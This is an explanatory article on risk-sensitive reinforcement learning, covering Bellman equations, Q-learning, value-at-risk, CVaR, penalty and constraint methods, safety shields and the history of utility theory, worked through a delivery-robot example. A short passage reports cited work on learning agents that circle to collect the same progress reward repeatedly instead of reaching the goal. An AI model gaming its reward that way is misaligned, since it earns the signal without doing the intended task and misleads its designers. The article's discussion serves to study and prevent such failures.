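# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for failure-sensitive applications: why it is needed and how it grew out of risk-averse control

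## Rewards, policies and what an average leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical signal called the reward. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how results spread around their average, and especially how bad the bad results are. Researchers in operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation) and control theory (the mathematics of steering machines and processes) had worked on that aim for decades before anyone built it into a learning algorithm.

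The risk-neutral version, which uses only the average, produced most of the field's well-known successes. The computing society ACM gave its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for their work on the foundations of reinforcement learning. ACM (2025) points to AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, the training of chatbots on human feedback, and uses in chip design and supply chains.

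### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the learner, or agent, is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. If a delivery robot's battery charge affects what happens next, the state has to include the charge. Otherwise, the same state and action could lead to different probabilities depending on the charge.

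A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Running a policy once produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Because the environment is partly random, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. The return $G$ therefore has a probability distribution, and the usual objective is to maximize its mean.

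Trying out every policy over every possible future would be hopeless. The Bellman equation, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, cuts the problem into single steps. Write $V(s)$ for the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. In words, the value of a state is the reward from the best action now plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the technical conditions under which exactly one function solves this equation, and under which the policy that takes the maximizing action in each state is optimal. One can find the solution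 by starting from any guess for $V$ and feeding it through the right-hand side again and again.

The trick works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. One can therefore average over the distant future first and store the result as a single number per state without changing the overall mean. Most other summaries of a distribution lack this property.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01 (a collision, say). The slow route always pays 4. One trip is one run, so the reward for the trip is the whole return. The fast route's mean is

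$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-500) = 4.9,$$

which beats 4, and a risk-neutral robot takes it.

Suppose the robot faces this choice every morning, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the 500 includes the cost of having it back in service the next day. The depot is then the only state, and its value satisfies the Bellman equation $V = \max(4.9,\ 4) + 0.9V$, so $V = 49$. If the robot acts optimally from tomorrow on, taking the fast route this morning is worth 49 and taking the slow route is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 49 = 48.1$.

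The last two numbers are action values, or Q-values. An action value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. The calculation required knowing the probability of a collision. Standard MDP theory, as ACM notes, assumes that everything about the process is known, whereas in reinforcement learning the environment and rewards can be unknown.

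Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the Q-values from experience alone. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, filled at first with guesses. It takes an action, looks at the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and nudges the entry for what it just did:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

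The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the reward plus the next estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets what fraction of that gap the agent closes in each update.

Suppose the robot's table already holds the right values, 49 and 48.1. A safe trip on the fast route gives an error of $10 + 44.1 - 49 = 5.1$, and a collision gives $-500 + 44.1 - 49 = -504.9$. A typical hundred trips include one collision, and the 99 errors of 5.1 from the safe trips add up to 504.9, so the errors cancel. A value is right when its errors average to zero, so another route with the same mean reward would also have a value of 49, however its outcomes were distributed.

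In the short run, the table's entries are rough estimates. With $\eta = 0.1$, one collision lowers the fast route's entry from 49 to about −1.5. A robot that always followed the higher entry would then take the slow route every morning, so the fast route's entry would never be updated and could not recover. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 if several conditions hold. The first prevents this failure by requiring that every action be tried infinitely often in every state, including actions that currently look bad. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and rewards must be bounded. The proof covers a plain look-up table, and other ways of storing the values may not converge correctly.

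### The same two routes by other measures

Everything so far has boiled a route down to its mean. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call this the risk-neutral paradigm and set two others beside it: the worst-case paradigm, which judges a system by the most harmful outcome, and a risk-averse one in between, which prefers distributions whose shape reflects a wish to reduce harm. For a single trip, the two routes look like this:

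| Measure | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.9 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | about 51 | 0 |
| Value-at-risk (5% quantile) | 10 | 4 |
| Conditional value-at-risk (average of the worst 5%) | −92 | 4 |
| Worst case | −500 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 independent trips | about 63% | 0 |

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. On the fast route, a safe trip lies 5.1 above the mean and a collision 504.9 below it, which gives a variance of about 2,575, almost all of it from the collisions. But squaring removes the sign of each deviation, so variance doesn't distinguish gains from losses. A route that gave a reward of −0.2 on 99% of trips and 509.8 on the remaining 1% would have the same mean and variance as the fast route, although its worst trips would lose only 0.2 points. Wang and Chapman make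 the same objection to using variance for flood levels, where only deviations above the mean cause damage.

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) is a quantile. The 5% VaR is the outcome 5% of the way along when outcomes are ordered from worst to best. On the fast route, collisions make up only the worst 1% of outcomes, so the 5% VaR is 10, and by this measure the fast route beats the slow one. If the collision were a hundred times worse, the 5% VaR would still be 10, though the mean would fall to about −490. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, regard this insensitivity to the far tail as useful when the data on extreme losses are poor, but dangerous when a position carries a small chance of an enormous loss.

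*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages the worst outcomes, whereas VaR gives only the threshold that bounds them. In a typical hundred fast trips, the worst five are one collision and four ordinary successes, so the CVaR at the 5% level is $(-500 + 4 \times 10)/5 = -92$. The successes are included because collisions alone do not fill up the 5%. The popular description of CVaR as the average of everything beyond the VaR fails here. The average of all outcomes strictly below 10 is −500, and the average of all outcomes at or below 10 is 4.9, since that includes every trip. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that CVaR has to split the probability concentrated at the quantile and include only as much of it as is needed to fill the tail.

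The ranking of the routes depends on the chosen fraction, $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.01, the fast route's CVaR is $10 - 5.1/\alpha$. The CVaR equals the ordinary mean, 4.9, at $\alpha = 1$, ties with the slow route's at $\alpha = 0.85$, and falls to −500 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

The *worst case* is −500 whether collisions happen once in a hundred trips or once in a million, because probabilities play no part in it. It does depend on which outcomes the analyst treats as possible. The slow route's worst case is 4 only because the example assumes nothing can go wrong there.

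The last row of the table follows from the chance that 100 independent trips all go well, which is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about 63%. With no collision, the fast route earns 1,000 over the hundred trips, and with exactly one (also about 37% likely) it earns 490. Both totals are more than the slow route's 400. In the remaining 26% of cases, there are two or more collisions and the total is −20 or lower.

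A failure probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the failure happens and 0 when it does not. Wang and Chapman therefore count methods that minimize the chance of a harmful event as risk-neutral. These methods still optimize an average, but of a different quantity.

Sometimes the mean cannot rank the options. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write that most people take a certain 50 over a 5% chance of 1,000, although both have a mean of 50. One way to express such a preference is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a decision maker values as much as the gamble.

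### Signs and symbols

Published formulas in this area are easy to misread because their signs and letters vary. From here on, $X$ is a reward or return to maximize, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The discount factor is $\gamma$. The degree of risk aversion is $\theta$, which is always positive, and a value near zero means nearly risk-neutral. CVaR averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more caution.

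Under this convention, the fast route's 5% CVaR is −92. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also start from rewards but flip the sign of CVaR, so their formula gives +92. They write $\beta$ for the discount factor and $\gamma$ for risk aversion. Sarykalin and colleagues work with losses and use $\alpha$ for a confidence level, so their $\alpha = 0.95$ corresponds to 0.05 here. In Wang and Chapman, $\alpha$ has the same meaning as here, but outcomes are costs and a negative $\theta$ means risk aversion.

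### Chance and ignorance

All the figures for the fast route assume that the 1% collision rate is known. A learner does not know this rate at first, so it faces a second kind of uncertainty. *Aleatory* (or "aleatoric") uncertainty is chance in the world itself, which remains however much one learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance, which more information can reduce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a die to illustrate the difference. How many sides the die has is an epistemic question, and which number a fair six-sided die will land on is an aleatory one.

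According to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), aleatory uncertainty in reinforcement learning comes from random rewards, random transitions between states and any randomness in the policy. Epistemic uncertainty reflects how thoroughly the agent has explored. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a crude way to estimate it by counting how often the agent has visited each state.

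Suppose the robot's operator knows only that the collision rate is either 0.5% or 1.5%, and thinks the two equally likely. For a single trip, the chance of a collision is still 1%, the mean reward is still 4.9 and the 5% CVaR is still −92. But the fast route averages 7.45 if the true rate is 0.5%, and 2.35 if it is 1.5%, which is less than the slow route's reward. Experience can help the operator learn which rate is true, since a hundred trips without a collision would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 73%. However much experience the operator gains, collisions will still happen at the true rate.

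The line between incomplete knowledge and random variation is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether they separate cleanly in large models, where the two interact. The same difficulty would arise for the robot if its collisions happened only on icy mornings, with one morning in twenty icy and a 20% chance of a collision on ice. A robot with no thermometer would treat this as a random 1% chance of collision every morning. A robot that could detect the ice would take the slow route on icy mornings and the fast one on all others, and it would average 9.7 without ever colliding.

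## Why failure-sensitive applications need risk management in learning

Sometimes an operator needs to consider only the average reward. If a company's robots make 100,000 independent trips by the fast route, the total reward will be about 490,000, give or take about 16,000, whereas the slow route would earn 400,000. The company can treat the roughly 1,000 collisions as a running cost, like worn tires. But in many applications, the trials are few, their outcomes are linked, or a failure is too serious to treat as a running cost.

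### Where the average stops helping

A cancer patient usually goes through a given course of treatment once. Suppose one regimen extends life by 24 months in 70% of cases and shortens it by 12 months in the other 30%, while another always extends it by 12 months. The first has the higher mean gain (13.2 months), which a hospital would see across thousands of patients, but each patient either gains 24 months or loses 12. Expected-utility theory recommends averaging even for a single choice, but it averages how much each outcome matters to the patient rather than the months themselves, and losing a year may matter more than gaining two.

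A vehicle collision may be irreversible. Suppose a crash puts the delivery robot permanently out of service. The value of always taking the fast route then satisfies $V = 0.99\,(10 + 0.9V) - 0.01 \times 500$, which gives about 45, against 40 for the slow route. A risk-neutral robot still takes the fast route, although its chance of surviving a year of daily trips is under 3%. That may be the right decision for a machine that can be replaced. For a car with people in it, no later reward makes up for a crash, and discounting gives less weight to later crashes. The car also has to act before a crash becomes unavoidable, because once it is heading for a wall too fast to stop, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the "viability kernel", the set of states from which a controller can still avoid failure forever.

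In a stormwater system, only high water levels cause harm. Wang and Chapman describe a network with automated valves that can release excess water into a combined sewer, which may then discharge untreated wastewater. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic meters. One controller lets the level peak at 900 in every storm. Another keeps the peak at 700 in 95% of storms but needs 1,500 in the rest. The second has the lower mean peak (740), but it spills 500 cubic meters in one storm out of twenty, while the first never spills. Comparing average spills instead of average levels identifies the better controller here if damage is proportional to the volume spilled. If the river can dilute ten small spills but not one large one, the average spill is misleading too.

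Portfolio gains and losses compound, so a good average return can hide a likely loss. Suppose an investment gains 50% or loses 40% each year with equal probability. Its mean growth is 5% a year, so after 20 years the mean wealth is about 2.7 times the original stake. But one good year and one bad year together leave $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of the money, so the median investor ends with about 35% of the stake, and only one investor in four comes out ahead. A designer can fix this by building the attitude to risk into the reward, using the yearly change in the logarithm of wealth, which averages about −0.05 for this investment.

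These calculations all treat the probabilities as known. The robot's fast route is no longer better on average once the collision rate passes about 1.18%, and a simulator could easily be wrong by that much. Measuring the rate through testing would also take many trips, since a route with a 1% collision rate has about a 5% chance of producing 300 trips in a row without a collision. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained a learning algorithm on simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a walking humanoid, and then changed features such as the pole's length or the friction of the ground. In many instances the trained policy failed completely. Control theorists have shown that certain kinds of risk aversion also protect against a wrong model, so even an operator who doesn't mind a gamble has a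 reason to be cautious.

Finally, learning itself can do damage. The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action, including those that cause collisions. An agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo could crash freely because it trained in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this agent with phone apps that learn when to send health prompts. Such an app gets few chances to learn from each person, and someone who receives badly timed prompts may delete it.

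*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) separates this exploration risk from risk in the environment, a division close to the one between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. An agent can learn from experience to avoid a hole in the floor, but if it slips at random, it may still fall in. A risk-averse objective mainly addresses the risk from random slips. It ranks policies by their outcomes, and the learner may have to experience some bad outcomes before it can rank them.

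### Three ways to judge a system

How much caution is reasonable depends on what the designer is willing to assume about the future. Of Wang and Chapman's three paradigms (risk-neutral, worst-case and risk-averse), the worst-case one makes no use of probabilities. It treats every uncontrolled influence, such as wind or rain, as the move of an opponent. With costs to minimize, its standard problem is

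$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w_0 \in F_0,\, \dots,\, w_{N-1} \in F_{N-1}} \Big[\, c_N(x_N) + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\big(x_t, \pi_t(x_t), w_t\big) \Big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi_t(x_t)$ is the policy's action in that state, $w_t$ is the disturbance, $F_t$ is the set of disturbances the designer considers possible, and $c_t$ is the cost. The opponent knows the policy and chooses the disturbances from these sets that maximize the cost.

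Wang and Chapman consider this approach suitable when the designer can state the bounds on the disturbances with enough certainty, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly over time, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They say it has been very successful in aerospace.

The conditions can fail in stormwater control, where nobody can name the largest possible storm and any bound the designer picks will shift as the climate changes. Chapman (2022), in *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems*, adds that assuming bounded disturbances rules out common noise models such as the bell curve, which gives some probability to values of any size. Choosing a very generous bound doesn't solve this, because a controller that always prepares for an enormous storm would keep the tank empty, and the city also wants water for irrigation and stored energy for electricity.

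*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) tested controllers for safety-critical continuous processes. A worst-case version of model predictive control, a method that replans at every step using a model, cut the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.7% to 11.2%, but it also reduced coverage, the share of cases cleared for use, from 93.2% to 71.4%.

The risk-averse paradigm keeps the probabilities but lets the designer say which features of the distribution matter. Chapman states the risk in each of several applications in three ways, two of which look like this:

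| Way of stating the risk | Cancer treatment | Hydroelectric dam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful event | Chance that healthy cells, as a share of the desired number, end at or below a doctor's minimum | Chance that a storm sends at least the permitted volume into the emergency spillway |
| Rule about events over time | In every cycle after the fifth, the share is at least 1 with probability 0.9 | Until the month's third storm, the chance of reaching the permitted volume stays below 5% |
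| Risk measure | Average share in the worst 1% of cases | Average volume above the permitted amount |

The probability of exceeding a limit counts a spill one cubic meter over it the same as a flood. The dam's risk measure accounts for the size of the spill, but it is still an ordinary average of a cost that is zero up to the limit, so a risk-neutral method can handle it. The cancer measure, a CVaR, averages only the worst 1% of cases, which a plain average over all patients cannot reproduce.

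### What practitioners ask for

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) write in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that in many real applications, respecting safety can matter much more than maximizing returns. The longer 2020 study lists nine obstacles to practical use. Several concern risk directly: learning from limited data on a live system, obeying limits that the system should never or rarely break, and working with rewards that have competing objectives or are poorly specified. Others, such as delays and the need for policies that operators can understand, make failures harder to prevent or diagnose.

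Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system owners often don't know exactly what they want to optimize. Some safety limits go unstated because everyone takes them for granted, and violations are so rare in the logs of existing systems that a learner can hardly infer the limits from data. For evaluation, they recommend reporting each objective separately, checking results for each group of users or machines, and looking at CVaR or at rare catastrophic outcomes directly. They also mention CVaR as one of many possible training objectives.

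For systems that interact with people, Gazi and colleagues put more weight on using scarce data well and on human review between deployments. They define the best policy by its expected reward.

Researchers who propose risk-sensitive methods argue more strongly for a different objective, as one would expect. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, warn that maximizing expected reward leaves policies open to rare catastrophes in healthcare, finance, robotics and driving. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, makes a similar case for routing, where a traveler with a deadline cares more about the chance of arriving on time than about the average journey. Practitioners clearly want fewer and milder failures, but whether they need a new objective depends on how far the usual one can be adapted to achieve this.

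### Why not simply raise the penalty for failure?

In the robot's case, a larger collision penalty is enough to prevent the risky choice, even if the robot still maximizes the average. With a collision penalty of $C$, the fast route's mean is $9.9 - 0.01C$, so the robot takes the slow route if the penalty is above 590. An engineer might therefore find risk management unnecessary.

The idea has proofs behind it too. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes unsafe states permanent and gives a reward of $-C$ at every step spent there. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps. That action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties begin. A safe action can earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe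 action always has the higher value if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for failure must exceed about 1.9 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 193 if it can take 50. A short-sighted learner needs such a large penalty because discounting removes most of the value of a delayed one.

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for systems without randomness. If failure comes within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, then any large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe and as good as the best safe controller. They cite a benchmark in which penalty methods did better than constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed for safety limits. In practice, a huge penalty can still cause numerical problems and poor exploration, so they expect the smallest sufficient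 penalty to work best.

So the engineer is right when some policy can avoid failure with certainty and the designer can find a big enough number. Otherwise, the idea has three problems.

No driving policy on a public road is certain never to crash, so the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize a crash relative to everything else. The right penalty is unknown, and designers have often chosen poorly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return.

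The same paper calculates the collision rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. (For the delivery robot, if a day in the depot is worth 0, that rate is one collision in 51 fast trips.) Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old before staying parked scored better than driving. Real-world standards hardly apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but they do apply to the other eight.

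Later work has refined the penalties, but designers still rely on guesswork to set them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a standard collision penalty that the designer sets by hand, and versions that scale it by damage or speed. In all of them, a near miss scores the same as careful driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) addresses this by adding a penalty based on the car's clearance from obstacles and other vehicles. This looks sensible, although *Reward (Mis)design* lists rewards for keeping a distance among the well-meant hints that can distort a policy.

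Finding the right penalty by trial and error also takes repeated training. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a designer needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that removed half of a neural network's connections. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty relaxes the safety requirement but looks like routine tuning to a colleague.

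Suppose the robot's operator needs a total of at least 14 points over two days, and yesterday's trip earned either 10 or 4. If it earned 10, the slow route is certain to reach the target, but if it earned 4, only the fast route can. The depot looks the same in either case, and the robot cannot work out which case it is in from a reward that depends only on the present state and action.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove this intuition formally. If the returns of two per-step reward functions, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. This rescaling doesn't change the attitude to risk, so no per-step reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic) of the total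 return. The logarithm worked for the portfolio only because wealth there is a product of yearly factors, so its logarithm is a sum.

Skalse and Abate discuss the theorem's limits. If the desired policy picks a fixed action in each state, some reward function will make it optimal, but the designer has to know the policy in advance to choose that function. And if only one path leads to each final state, a reward at the end can be any function of the total, but this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

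Farhi's more practical solution adds the number of points still needed to the state. In the robot's case this number is 4 or 10, so the learner can tell the two mornings apart. Since a probability is itself a mean, ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can then maximize the chance of reaching the target. The engineer is therefore partly right that maximizing an average is enough. But the designer has had to replace the original reward with a risk criterion and enlarge the state so that the learner can follow that criterion, which is already risk-sensitive learning. The larger state space also gives the learner more to learn.

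**A probability limit must hold.** If the operator accepts a collision risk of at most 0.5% per morning, the best policy is to toss a coin and take the fast route on heads, which earns 4.45 on average. No collision penalty makes this policy better than all others. With a penalty below 590, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. Above 590, it always takes the slow route and earns less than it could within the limit. At exactly 590, every mixture of the two routes has the same value, including those that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues make this argument with an equally small example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks where the permitted risk is above zero.

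The problem can arise even without randomness. Ramirez and colleagues minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with the requirement that $\sin x$ stay below some level between 0 and 1. The solution is where $\sin x$ just reaches that level. If the designer minimizes $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead, any $c$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which violates the requirement, and any $c$ above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is lower than it needs to be.

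### Constraints, shields and people

The obvious remedy is to state the limit directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner maximizes expected reward subject to a limit on the expected total of a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions. A common method adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is under the limit. For the robot, the penalty would hover around 590, and the robot would switch back and forth, going fast on about half of the mornings.

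The designer then chooses an easily understood limit, such as 0.5%, and the algorithm looks for the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues report that this approach hit a target in a classification task across a wide range of settings, whereas none of the fixed penalties they tried did. In the cosine example, however, it found the right answer only when the adjustments were damped enough. The researchers also warn that a limit that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

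For failure-sensitive uses, the bigger weakness is that a ceiling on expected cost limits only the average. A limit of 5 points per trip allows either a 500-point collision once every hundred trips or a 5-point scratch on every trip. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the ceiling limits the probability of failure, which is how Geibel and Wysotzki's constrained learner used it in 2005, but it doesn't account for how bad the failures are. A designer who cares about severity can combine constraints with risk measures by putting the ceiling on the CVaR of the cost.

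A shield is a separate mechanism that checks the learner's actions and replaces the dangerous ones. In one version that Massiani and colleagues describe, a backup controller takes over when the system is about to leave the viability kernel. Another uses a control barrier function, which marks the boundary of a safe region and identifies which actions keep the system inside it. Either can be added to any learned policy and, unlike a new objective, can in principle protect people during training as well as afterwards. Shields are difficult to build because the designer must know the system well enough to locate the point of no return, and finding a valid barrier function can be as hard as designing the controller itself. A shield also cannot protect against dangers it cannot predict. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that a learner without information about the limits may come to rely routinely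 on its safety controller.

Whether a human can override a system depends on how much time there is between its actions. A doctor can review a treatment between cycles, and an engineer can check a building's heating controller, which may act only every few minutes, but nobody can approve the commands of a robot that acts every few milliseconds. Handing control to something or someone else also has drawbacks. *DEPLOY-RL* includes the fallback burden and the time to recovery in its measures of success, along with unsafe approvals.

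Each of these remedies can usefully be combined with a risk-averse objective. A shield, for example, blocks only the failures its designer foresaw. Among the actions it allows, a risk-neutral policy will still choose the one with the highest average return, even if that action has a small chance of a very bad outcome.

### What a cautious objective cannot fix

Risk aversion does not fix a wrong reward. For example, the seven driving rewards that rank a crash above a parked car would still do so if a designer replaced the mean with VaR, CVaR or the worst case. Both outcomes in that comparison are certain, and all four measures of a certain outcome equal the outcome itself.

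Subtler mistakes in the reward survive in the same way. *Reward (Mis)design* describes agents that circle to collect the same reward for progress repeatedly and never reach the goal. Because circling reliably earns reward, a risk-averse learner might be even more likely to choose it. If the reward leaves out passengers' comfort, no part of the return's distribution contains information about comfort, and the worst 5% of drives will be those that were slow or ended in a crash.

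The same goes for events that never occur in training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that their learners performed much worse when sensors froze or dropped out. If a learner trains in a simulator with perfect sensors, its CVaR calculation will include no such episodes. Similarly, a delivery robot trained only in summer will have no icy mornings among its worst 5% of episodes.

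## Operations research: utility and variance in sequential decisions, 1952 to 1989

A designer who wants a cautious objective has to specify how much caution is worth. Economists had studied that question for single gambles long before operations researchers studied it for sequences of decisions, and the operations researchers built their theory with the economists' tools.

### Putting a value on one gamble

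In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli discussed a puzzle now called the St. Petersburg paradox. In one version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each case adds 1 ducat to the expected prize (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), and the cases never end, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet few people would pay even 20 ducats to play. Bernoulli argued that people care about the usefulness of money, or its utility, and that an extra ducat is less useful to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth only 4 ducats.

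John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that averaging utilities follows from a few rules of consistent choice. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gives five such rules in a chapter of Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). A decision maker must rank the prizes without going in circles, since someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original prize. For any prize between the best and the worst, there must be a gamble between those two that the decision maker considers exactly as good. The decision maker must also be willing to swap things of equal value, must prefer a higher chance of the better prize, and must care only about the final probabilities when a gamble has several stages, a rule Howard calls the "no fun in gambling" axiom.

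For each prize, the decision maker considers some chance of winning the best prize exactly as good as the prize itself. In the proof, that chance is the prize's utility. Replacing every prize in a gamble with its equivalent chance turns the gamble into a single chance of winning the best prize. This chance is the average of the prizes' utilities, which is the gamble's expected utility. A decision maker who prefers higher chances must therefore prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility.

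Howard presents the rules as a description of how people wish they decided. In his example, a man's answers to one set of questions imply that $40 has a utility of 0.75, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. When asked directly what chance of winning $100 is as good as having $40, he says 0.8, which implies a utility of 0.8. Howard expects small conflicts like this in any long interview.

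In 1952, Harry Markowitz proposed a simpler way to compare investments, using only the mean and variance of the return. If two independent stocks each have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, an investor who puts half the money in each still expects 5%, but the standard deviation falls to about 14%. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that this was a static problem, in which the investor chooses the proportions once, with known means and variances.

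In the 1960s, Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed a measure that connects the two approaches. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of a utility function $u$ at wealth $x$ is $-u''(x)/u'(x)$, which is larger where the curve bends more sharply. For a small gamble, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus half this coefficient times the variance. An investor with any smooth utility therefore behaves roughly as Markowitz recommended when the stakes are small, but the weight on variance can change with wealth.

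### The delta property

Someone who values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25 might reason that if both prizes rise by $100, the gamble must be worth $125. Howard calls this the delta property, under which adding a sure amount $\Delta$ to every outcome adds $\Delta$ to the certainty equivalent. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility violates it. Under that utility, an even chance of 100 or 200 is worth about 141, which is 9 below the mean. If both prizes rise by 1,000, the gamble is worth about 1,149, only 1 below the new mean, because the same spread matters less to someone richer.

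The delta property leaves very few utility functions. The discount for a small gamble is half the Arrow-Pratt coefficient times the variance, and the property requires this discount to be the same at every level of wealth. The coefficient must therefore be a constant, $\theta$. The equation $-u''(x) = \theta u'(x)$ has only two kinds of solution: a straight line if $\theta = 0$, and an exponential otherwise. A straight line gives back the mean. The exponential with positive $\theta$ gives the certainty equivalent

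$$\mathrm{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big].$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $X$ multiplies the expectation by $e^{-\theta\Delta}$, and the logarithm turns that factor back into an added $\Delta$. If $X$ is Gaussian, the formula gives exactly the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance. Control theorists soon used this result for linear systems with Gaussian noise.

For the delivery robot's fast route, which pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, the certainty equivalent at $\theta = 0.001$ is

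$$-1000 \,\ln\big(0.99\, e^{-0.01} + 0.01\, e^{0.5}\big) \approx 3.4.$$

The slow route is worth 4 at every $\theta$ because it involves no risk. As a rule of thumb, a decision maker with risk aversion $\theta$ is roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of gaining $1/\theta$ or losing half that amount.

| $\theta$ | Even gamble that is just acceptable | Certainty equivalent of the fast route | Mean minus $\theta/2$ times variance | Choice by certainty equivalent |
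|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Gain 2,000 or lose 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.3 | Fast |
| 0.001 | Gain 1,000 or lose 500 | 3.4 | 3.6 | Slow |
| 0.01 | Gain 100 or lose 50 | −87 | −8 | Slow |

The preferred route changes at $\theta \approx 0.00063$. The mean-variance approximation is good enough near that value, but at $\theta = 0.01$ it badly understates the discount for risk because it ignores the skewness of the distribution. Exponential utility accounts for skewness, so at $\theta = 0.01$ it gives −87 for the fast route but 0.8 for the route with the same mean and variance, which returns −0.2 on 99% of trips and 509.8 on the rest.

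Choosing $\theta$ requires judgment, and people within an organization seldom agree on it. The same 1984 collection reprints a study by Carl Spetzler, who interviewed 36 executives of one company in the 1960s and fitted a curve to each one's attitude to risk. The company's policy makers needed two negotiating sessions to agree on a common curve, and they adopted it only for a trial.

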